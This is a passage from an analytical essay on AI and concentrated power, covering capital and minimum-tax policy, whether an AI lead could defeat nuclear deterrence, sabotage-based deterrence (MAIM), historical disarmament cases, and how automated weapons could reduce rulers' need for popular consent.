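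Davidson's last objection is that members of a bloc could later be left behind themselves. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of output can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop them, because democracies that had united against dictatorships would have less reason to split, and the government of a single country could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

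Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, was well coordinated internally and kept its technology from spreading. It might then make its lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether anyone could stop technology from spreading for long enough, and he deliberately leaves out the chance that other countries would respond with force.

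Davidson also applies the argument to companies. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, after nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He considers this unlikely. He expected a doubling time of about a year at first, although he later wrote that faster doubling seemed more plausible than he had thought. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene before a company got that far.

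### Who pays a tax on capital

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both Trammell and Patel's forecast and their remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but thinks it will approach 100% only under extreme conditions, with either machines that substitute perfectly for people in every task or capital that grows without limit. Investors keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine must earn 33% of its cost every year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that as machines accumulate, investors stop adding capital, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%. Rapid obsolescence, which Trammell and Patel say makes capital more mobile, is therefore a reason for Albrecht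 to expect less capital.

He objects to the remedy because workers would bear the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half of all income from capital, savers will fund only projects that earn at least 10% before tax. Nobody builds the projects that would earn between 5% and 10%, so workers have fewer machines to work with and their wages fall. International coordination would stop savers from moving their money to another country, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

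This argument is strongest during the transition, when most people still live on wages. If wages became a small part of income, people would lose little from a further fall in wages and might gain a lot from tax-funded payments. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and by more than a similar tax would today, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality. The result also depends on savers insisting on a fixed return. Albrecht uses this assumption as a long-run benchmark and does not claim to know that it will hold.

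For a government worried about rivals, slower growth matters mainly if it affects only one country. If every major power levied a tax at the same rate, all of them would grow more slowly, but their relative strength would stay roughly the same. Coordination can therefore remove the fear of falling behind.

In another reply, a reader of the essay expected AI systems to end up owning most capital, because they would understand a fast-changing economy better than human investors. A tax that relied on human owners declaring their income would then miss much of the economy.

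### Taxes that are hard to escape

Albrecht cites another economist, Basil Halperin, who pointed out that governments could still tax consumption or land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes would do the least damage as AI replaces human labour. They distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum an investor needs to make it, from rent, which is any return above that. A tax on normal returns discourages investment, while a tax on rent takes money that the investor did not need as an incentive.

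Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption while humans still do most of the consuming. A constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1+τ) on wages and existing wealth. For example, if a 100% tax doubles all prices, people's pay and savings buy half as much. The tax doesn't favour spending now over saving, so it doesn't change the incentive to invest. In their model of an economy without labour, a government could set this tax extremely high and give everyone an equal payment from the revenue. In practice, tax evasion and the difficulty of administering the tax would limit how high it could go.

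A consumption tax does little to distort investment and is relatively hard to avoid by moving abroad. People pay it where they live, so a company cannot lower its customers' bills by moving its data centre. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when households buy them and exempt businesses that use them to produce something else. A tax on chips would discourage investment and, if only one country imposed it, would also encourage companies to build elsewhere. The very rich can still avoid a consumption tax by emigrating or spending their money abroad.

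Some sources of economic rent are easier to move abroad than others. Land can't be moved, but a tax on it can raise only limited revenue. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded what it earned. Korinek and Lockwood also list radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits, unique datasets and monopoly profits as sources of rent. A government can tax spectrum used in its territory with little risk of capital flight. Monopoly profit from software is easier to move, because a company can transfer the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report the profit there.

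The main weakness of a consumption tax is that it does not tax ownership. An owner who spends little and reinvests the rest pays little tax and keeps gaining power. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer to redistribute capital itself, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. Korinek and Lockwood also turn to taxing capital at a later stage, when AI systems reinvest most of what they produce and humans consume little of it. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, and in their simplest model the best yearly harvest equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

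That model does not include a rival country. If two countries started with equal AI capital and only one harvested 4% a year, that country would have two thirds as much as the other after ten years and half as much after 17. These ratios hold at any growth rate, as long as the countries are otherwise alike. A modest harvest would therefore leave some time to negotiate, but not unlimited time.

Public investment funds avoid much of this problem. A government that buys shares in AI companies at the market price gives their owners no reason to leave, and it can buy shares in foreign companies too. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. But private companies, which do not sell shares to the public, held 19% of American corporate capital by Trammell and Patel's figures, up from 8% in 2000, and small investors have difficulty buying into the most promising ones.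 A small stake in a foreign company also brings income but little control, and the company's home government could freeze the stake in a dispute.

### France in 1983

France in the early 1980s is a standard example of economic pressure from abroad defeating a reforming government. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981, the Socialists nationalised most large banks and several of the biggest industrial groups. They also introduced a wealth tax, raised the minimum wage and spent heavily to reduce unemployment. At the time, the United States, Britain and West Germany were keeping interest rates high or restraining spending to bring down inflation. French households spent much of their extra income on imports, the trade deficit grew and investors sold francs. Despite tightening controls on moving money abroad, the government had to devalue the franc three times between October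 1981 and March 1983.

By then Mitterrand had to either leave the European Monetary System, which kept the franc close to West Germany's currency, and restrict imports, or stay in and make the franc credible by cutting spending. He chose to stay. The government raised taxes, cut its budget and limited how much money tourists could take abroad. In 1986 a conservative government began to sell the nationalised companies and abolished the wealth tax, which the Socialists brought back after they returned to power in 1988. Some reforms, such as a fifth week of paid holiday, survived.

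Taxes on capital were only a small part of the problem. French prices rose by about 12% in 1982, more than twice as fast as West German ones, so investors had good reason to sell francs regardless of who owned the banks. The episode is better evidence about the risks of stimulating one economy alone than about the effects of public ownership. If West Germany had stimulated its economy in the same year, its consumers would have bought more French goods, which would have reduced the French deficit.

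### The 15% minimum tax

Countries have also undercut one another on company taxes for decades. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from around 40% in 1980 to less than 25% by 2020. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate in talks run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year would pay at least 15% in every country where they operated.

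The law firm Mayer Brown describes how the rules pass the right to collect the tax from one country to the next. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some allowances, the group owes another €10 million to reach the 15% minimum. The country where it earned the profit can collect this with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can divide the €10 million among themselves. The group pays €15 million in every case, so a tax haven that doesn't collect the top-up loses that revenue to other countries.

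This design reduces the need for trust, because a country can charge 15% without fearing that a neighbour will attract its companies with a lower rate. Ireland long attracted multinationals with a 12.5% rate. It now expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

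The OECD studied the global minimum tax's first year, 2024, by comparing companies just above the €750 million revenue threshold with companies just below it. The tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, with little sign that it had reduced investment or employment, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses*. The OECD had earlier projected $155 billion to $192 billion a year once the system was fully established. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the costs strikingly large for such modest revenue. The finding on investment is encouraging but limited, because one year is too short for companies to move many factories and companies near the threshold are tiny compared with Google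 or Microsoft.

The United States never put the global minimum tax rules into law. President Donald Trump rejected the deal on the first day of his second term, and Congress considered extra taxes on companies from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The other members of the G7 conceded in June 2025. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* announced on 5 January 2026 that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted a compromise. Groups with an American parent can now choose to owe nothing under the rules that let the home country or third countries collect the missing tax, on the ground that American law already has its own minimum taxes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this a "historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty" in the US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from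 Biden Global Tax Plan*.

American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes. A tax haven cannot easily exempt them, because a top-up tax that spared American companies would lose its official status, according to Mayer Brown. Alex Cobham, who leads the Tax Justice Network, therefore overstated the change when he complained in its *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms* that governments had given up their right to tax businesses within their own borders. But an American group that earns profits in a country without a top-up tax now owes only what American law requires on them.

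To keep the exemption, the United States must maintain a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, including state taxes, and a minimum tax of at least 15% on the profits that large companies report to shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026), a commentary on the deal, argues that this restricts future Congresses.

The system has thus survived the partial withdrawal of its most powerful member, but the exemption covers the companies that matter most for AI, since the five that own most of the world's AI computing power are all American. The bargaining also showed that a country with a large enough economy can get better terms for its own companies by threatening those of other countries.

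### Proposals for a global tax on AI profits

The United States could also tax the largest AI companies more heavily on its own. In *Why Doesn't the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?*, published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Zorka Milin notes that the United States taxes corporations less than comparable countries do, and argues that higher rates would not make it less competitive. In *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, the economist Kimberly Clausing proposes strengthening American corporate taxes while bringing them closer to those that other countries might adopt together.

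Other countries would get little from an American tax unless the United States shared the revenue. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* estimates that Google pays more than 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. Replacing workers with AI could further reduce other countries' tax revenue. Taxes and social contributions average 34.9% of the cost of employing someone in OECD countries, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2% and applies only to profit.

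Windfall Trust proposes two changes that build on the existing agreement. First, governments would gradually raise the 15% minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%, while each country set its own rates for smaller ones. By a rough estimate, this would raise an extra $400 billion a year or more. Second, governments would revive a stalled plan to tax some profits where customers live. Under that plan, profit above 10% of revenue counts as "residual", and countries share the right to tax a quarter of it in proportion to sales. A company with revenue of $400 billion and profit of $140 billion would have a residual of $100 billion, of which countries could tax $25 billion. A country with a tenth of the company's sales could tax $2.5 billion of that profit. Windfall Trust suggests raising the shared portion from a quarter of the residual to as much as half.

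The proposal has weaknesses. It would give companies a reason to split into smaller ones, and American opposition has already stalled the sharing plan and weakened the minimum tax. Windfall Trust presents the proposal as a long-term strategy that might become possible after a political or economic upheaval.

Taxing profits according to sales may be more robust, because a company can move its data centres and patents but not its customers. The Tax Justice Network wants a United Nations tax convention to go further and divide a multinational's entire profit among countries according to its workers and sales. The formula would have to rely more on sales as automation shrank companies' workforces. The United States has stayed away from those talks, but other countries could apply such a tax to American companies that wanted to sell to their citizens. Their leverage would depend on the size of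 their markets, so it would weaken if the American economy outgrew theirs, and they would have to expect retaliation.

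## Whether a lead in AI gives military dominance

A country that reformed or restrained its AI alone could lose investment, and a rival with better AI might develop weapons that let it dictate the country's policies. This argument against reforming alone holds only if a lead in AI brings military superiority and the reformer has no protection against it. A nuclear deterrent is the strongest protection any state can have, so much of the debate is about whether AI could defeat one.

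### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Battlefield superiority falls well short of this. American forces won most of their battles in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but the United States lost both wars. The power to coerce a weaker state also falls well short. The United States could force changes on Swiss banks, but it could not have made the Soviet Union hold free elections. Even the American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe and building its own bomb.

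A small country can lose its independence to a neighbour that is too weak to dominate the world. Evidence that AI will not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage is therefore reassuring mainly for large powers.

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state has to overcome the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Patell and Guest point out that the attacker must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it can accept. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways to attempt this. The attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down any missiles the rival still launches.

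### The case that AI could defeat a deterrent

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear forces have been safe mainly because a disarming attack would be too expensive. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The side building missiles can then always outspend the defence. If AI automated most of the research, engineering and paperwork behind the interceptor and reduced its price to $100,000, the defence could outspend the missiles instead. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could afford several such projects at once:

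- Radar satellites could look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers could detect them down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them.
- The same radar satellites could track the trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles.
- Tens of thousands of interceptors could wait in orbit for any missile that survived the first strike.
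- More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. A government might find that easier to order.

AI could also find security flaws in a rival's warning systems and use them to confuse or delay its response. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command centres and nuclear weapons unusually quickly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.)

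A tenfold fall in costs is optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70% of their money on research and administration. Eliminating all of that would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Some parts could get much cheaper. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. But the calculation also assumes that the rival's costs do not fall at all. A country whose models were seven months behind would probably get many of the same savings a little later.

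### Why a disarming strike would still be a gamble

The political scientist James Fearon sets out the case against a lead in AI giving military dominance in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. He doubts that AI will make possible either a disarming strike or a near-perfect missile defence, unless it also gives one side something like mind control.

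The main difficulty is that almost everything has to work at once, without a rehearsal. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. According to Winter-Levy, a single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. In practice the chances would not be independent. One breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine, or one flaw in the method might let them all survive, and the attacker could not find out which without starting a nuclear war.

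Many countermeasures are cheap. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An army can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. The defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's to do these things. Winter-Levy says that the missile defence the United States is discussing, by contrast, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. The defender can also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of concern about American missile defence, and Fearon notes that a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into a rival's territory in advance.

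Cyberattacks on command networks are harder to assess. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, some already vulnerable, and even an attack that only delayed retaliation could give other weapons time to work. But attackers cannot safely test their software on the real target, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for use if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response if its leaders were dead.

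There is less agreement about a strike that mostly succeeds. If an attacker destroyed 90% of a rival's 300 warheads, 30 would remain. Most academic specialists think retaliation with those 30 would still be ruinous, so destroying the other 270 would change little. American policymakers, however, have long seen a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and have tried to limit the damage a rival could do. AI could therefore make a president more willing to risk a war without making victory safe. How much retaliation is acceptable depends on the leader and the stakes, so better technology cannot settle the matter. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, argues on technical grounds that a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely even if only one country had powerful AI.

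### If progress is too fast to answer

The case against a lead in AI giving military dominance depends on rivals having time to respond. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrents. Slower progress would let rivals adapt or catch up.

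Some defences take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. A defect that AI exposed in 2032 could be very hard to correct. Netting and decoys take much less time, but a government will not deploy them against a threat it hasn't noticed. Winter-Levy sees a particular danger in AI that gets better at analysing intelligence a country already collects. Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit, but they might not know that AI had begun to find their launchers in old satellite images.

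The attacker would also need time. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into useful capabilities at a reasonable cost. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. He also sees limits that no amount of intelligence would remove. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI system cannot know the choice until the order goes out.

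Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that people can reason about such limits. They suggest humans speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but not a reason to think a disarming strike is likely. For the kinds of AI progress people can currently describe, the sceptics have the better case. The most worrying exception is a secret breakthrough in intelligence or cyberwarfare, which would need little new hardware.

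### What protects a country that reforms

North Korea shows how much protection a secure nuclear force could give a country that fell behind. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output but have not been able to make it give up its weapons, and invading it would be extremely dangerous. Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than its rivals do about removing it.

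A reforming country with such a force could therefore lag well behind in AI and still be very hard to conquer. It would have to keep its deterrent up to date, so it could not hold back on the software and sensors that protect its submarines. The deterrent would also protect only its vital interests. Nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a tax treaty, and a rival could use trade sanctions to demand changes that did not threaten the government's survival.

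Countries that rely on an ally, such as Japan and Germany, have to worry about the ally's priorities. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own nuclear weapons. If a hostile country's lead in AI made war with it more dangerous, the ally might become less willing to fight. The ally might also oppose the reform. The United States protects many of the countries that want to tax its AI companies, and could make its protection conditional on their not doing so.

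Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, yet they are not completely at the mercy of nuclear powers. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites research by Sechser and Fuhrmann that found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Carrying out a nuclear threat, even against a country that could not retaliate in kind, would do the attacker enormous political damage. AI-guided conventional weapons would be easier to use, so threats to use them would be more credible.

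Fearon accepts that the first countries to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to take territory from opponents without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan do in Nagorno-Karabakh. Once both sides have the technology, he guesses that it will favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. That advantage would help a small country only if it could buy or build such weapons. A poor country with no protector would take a much greater risk by giving up military AI than France or China would.

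### Countries that gave up weapons

No country has yet given up a lead in military AI, but several have given up other weapons or an entire army.

| Country | What it gave up | What it received | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 1948 | Its small army | Support under a new defence treaty among American states | Two incursions from Nicaragua failed, and it still has no army |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six atomic bombs | No security guarantee, but easier relations with other countries | No foreign power attacked it, and apartheid ended |
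| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads left by the Soviet Union | Reactor fuel, aid and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | An unfinished nuclear programme, chemical weapons and longer-range missiles | Relief from American sanctions and restored diplomatic relations | NATO bombed government forces during a revolt in 2011, and rebels killed its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi |

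Abolishing the army removed a force that might have overthrown Costa Rica's leader, José Figueres. Disarmament thus reduced one danger of concentrated power at home, while other American states helped deal with the danger from abroad. Costa Rica kept a police force and the legal right to raise an army in an emergency. When Nicaraguan troops occupied disputed land in 2010, Costa Rica went to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015.

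South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons was easier because its main foreign threats were disappearing, as Cuban troops left Angola and the Soviet Union withdrew from the region. Many historians also suspect that the white government did not want to leave atomic bombs to a government that black South Africans would elect. The case shows that a state can safely give up nuclear weapons when it no longer has an enemy likely to invade, but a country in an AI race is not in that position.

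Ukraine is the most discouraging example, but it did not give up a working deterrent. Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch the long-range missiles. Ukraine might have gained control of some warheads with enough time and money, but it was poor, and both Russia and the United States were pressing it to give them up. It did so in return for political assurances, with no promise that anyone would fight for it. American and European governments later sent weapons that helped it resist the invasion, but the 1994 agreement did not oblige them to.

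Libya had even less to give up, as much of its nuclear equipment was still in crates and it was probably years from having a bomb. NATO intervened while Gaddafi was trying to crush a revolt. North Korea nevertheless cited his fall as proof that disarming was a mistake. Libya is an awkward precedent for anyone worried about concentrated power, because a nuclear weapon might have deterred NATO from helping Libyans against their dictator.

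The four countries were not a random sample, since governments tend to disarm when they feel fairly safe or have little choice. Still, Costa Rica's experience suggests that help from states with their own reasons to give it protects a disarmed country better than written assurances like those Ukraine received. A country considering giving up military AI unilaterally has the most reason for caution if a powerful neighbour claims its territory.

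### Preventive war

A country that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power might attack while it still can. This would be a preventive war, which a country starts because it expects to do worse by fighting later. It differs from a pre-emptive war, which a country starts because it believes the other side is about to attack.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to show when fear of a rival could lead to war. Suppose a country is certain that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and believes the rival will use it to destroy the country's independence with probability p. Let c be the harm to the country from fighting now, and V the harm from losing its independence. The country will attack if pV is greater than c. If losing its independence would be five times as bad as fighting now, it will attack when p is above 20%.

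Uncertainty makes war less attractive. If the same country thought the rival had only an even chance of gaining the advantage, and that an attack had only an even chance of preventing it, p would have to exceed 80%. This does not account for the possibility that a failed attack would make the rival more hostile.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the RAND collection, points out that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy it, in which case spying would be more useful than bombing. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Leaders might take a similar risk if they saw a rival's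 AI systems rapidly improving themselves. A dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories could give them another reason to fight.

A country that restrains its own AI gives its rivals less reason to attack it. But it may become more afraid of them, especially if it cannot reliably tell how quickly they are advancing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that this fear could restrain an AI race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats the central claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead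 in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would probably threaten to sabotage the project before that happened. It could begin by secretly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, damage the data centres. A country that expected this would have less reason to try to build a decisive lead.

If MAIM worked, one country could restrain its own AI development without an agreement that its rivals do the same. It would need to keep the ability to disrupt AI projects abroad, so that it could stop a rival from getting too far ahead.

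A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but the victim might recover from them. Deterrence also requires the threatening state to communicate a clear limit, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the MAIM proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. The limit would be hard to define because, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains, no single level of capability brings supremacy. That depends on the gap between the two countries, which neither can measure reliably from outside.

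Pimpale thinks that sabotage would work only early in a race, because a country with a large enough lead will already have trained the AI systems it needs. But that is when a rival government has the least evidence that an attack is necessary. If it waits for better evidence, it may attack too late to stop the leading country.

The threat of retaliation might not deter a country that was losing. Mueller observes that such a country might accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for greater damage to the leader's. That willingness makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but it also makes sabotage more likely. A cyberattack that the victim could not trace would be especially tempting.

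*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, so that rivals gain less from attacking it. Spare capacity and better security would protect a country whether it wanted to develop AI more slowly or race ahead. A reformer that relied on sabotage could not stop its rivals from adopting these measures.

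## Automated weapons against a disarmed population

Nuclear weapons and allies can protect a state that falls behind in AI, but many states have neither, and these defenses don't help citizens whose own government uses automated weapons against them. In either case, the people attacked may be a disarmed population, meaning they lack means of force comparable to their attacker's. People who own guns can still be disarmed in this sense. Many Iraqi households kept rifles under Saddam Hussein, and he stayed in power for 24 years.

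Citizens facing their own rulers have some advantages over a people facing a foreign power. Their rulers usually need them to work and pay taxes, while a foreign power may want only land or minerals. Their rulers' soldiers also come from the same towns and families as they do.

The argument about rulers is that they have always depended on people willing to carry out their orders, and that automation reduces the number of people they need. Suitable weapons are becoming available, and armed forces have already used drones against civilians.

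### Why rulers depend on consent

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, Étienne de La Boétie asked around 1550 why whole nations obey a single tyrant. He answered that people let themselves be governed, and that a tyrant falls when they withdraw their support, without anyone having to attack him. He also observed that a tyrant deals directly with only a few people. Five or six favourites control some six hundred others, who control six thousand more, and each level profits from the arrangement.

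David Hume argued in 1741 that governors have to rely on opinion because the governed always outnumber them. He wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". On this view, a ruler can do without the consent of most people as long as he has the consent of those who carry the weapons. A machine has no opinion in Hume's sense, so automated weapons might let a ruler do without that consent too.

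In the 20th century the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a strategy for protest movements. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) summarises his view that a government rests on "pillars of support" such as businesses, religious organisations, civic groups and the security forces. Protesters try to make those groups stop cooperating. A strike, for example, can turn companies against a government they used to support. If the government still refuses to compromise, the army or senior politicians may eventually abandon it.

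### How often soldiers change sides

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared the outcomes of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or create a new state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns did better because they attract more participants and because violence against unarmed people often turns a government's own supporters against it.

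Nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often when security forces defected. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, not individual desertions. They write that defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a campaign had an even chance of success without defections, defections would raise that chance to about 98%, roughly doubling it. E-International Relations' review of their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports a 60% increase in the probability of success. Defections had no significant effect on violent campaigns.

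These numbers do not prove that defections cause success. Soldiers may change sides because they can see that the government is about to fall, and Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their method cannot rule this out. Their data also leave out movements that governments crushed before anyone noticed them. Large-scale defections occurred in only 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, officials and other civilians withdrew their support but soldiers did not. Citizens could therefore have some power over a ruler with an automated army, as long as the ruler still needed officials and workers.

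Protest has become less effective since the 1990s. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, while the success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8%. Data Chenoweth published in 2022 showed that nonviolent campaigns were succeeding at their lowest rate in more than a century. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center, which counts only movements that demand democracy, finds that governments have defeated about 90% of them since 2010.

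Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and organisers relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Cebul adds that governments have become better at finding and arresting dissidents in advance, which prevents the mass gatherings where soldiers have to choose whether to shoot. All this happened with human police and soldiers, so governments' need for consent was already a weaker protection than Sharp's theory might suggest.

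### How automation changes the numbers

Military planners have a rule of thumb, popularised by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan in 1995, that controlling a restless population takes about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. A ruler of 50 million people would need 1 million personnel. If a machine could do the work of one of them, and one person could supervise 100 machines, the ruler would need 10,000 supervisors. If every ten machines also needed a technician, the ruler would need another 100,000 people.

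| | Human force | Supervisors only | Supervisors and technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Share of the population | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 450 |
| Each person's share of a $1 billion bonus | $1,000 | $100,000 | About $9,100 |

A ruler who needs one person in 50 has to recruit from most of society, including families that dislike the government. A ruler who needs only one in 5,000 can choose relatives, party members or people from a favoured region, pay them very well and watch each one closely.

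The rule of thumb is weak. Later research on counterinsurgency found no reliable threshold, and a government that most people accept needs far fewer personnel. The United States, for example, has fewer than three police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. But the hundredfold reduction depends on how many machines one person can supervise and how much maintenance they need, not on the starting number.

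A small force also has disadvantages for the ruler. Ten thousand people can organise a coup more easily than a million can, and Rome's imperial guards murdered several emperors. Each supervisor who refused an order would take 100 machines out of action, unless the ruler could immediately hand them to someone else. Software for reassigning machines may therefore matter as much as the number of supervisors. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A faction that controlled an automated force might be able to seize power without persuading anyone.

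Surveillance has also required many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. Software can already read messages and recognise faces with a much smaller staff. The Duck of Minerva essay *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argued that linking such tools to autonomous weapons would give leaders a strong incentive to oppress people rather than provide for them. Leaders would also no longer have to share the state's money with their enforcers.

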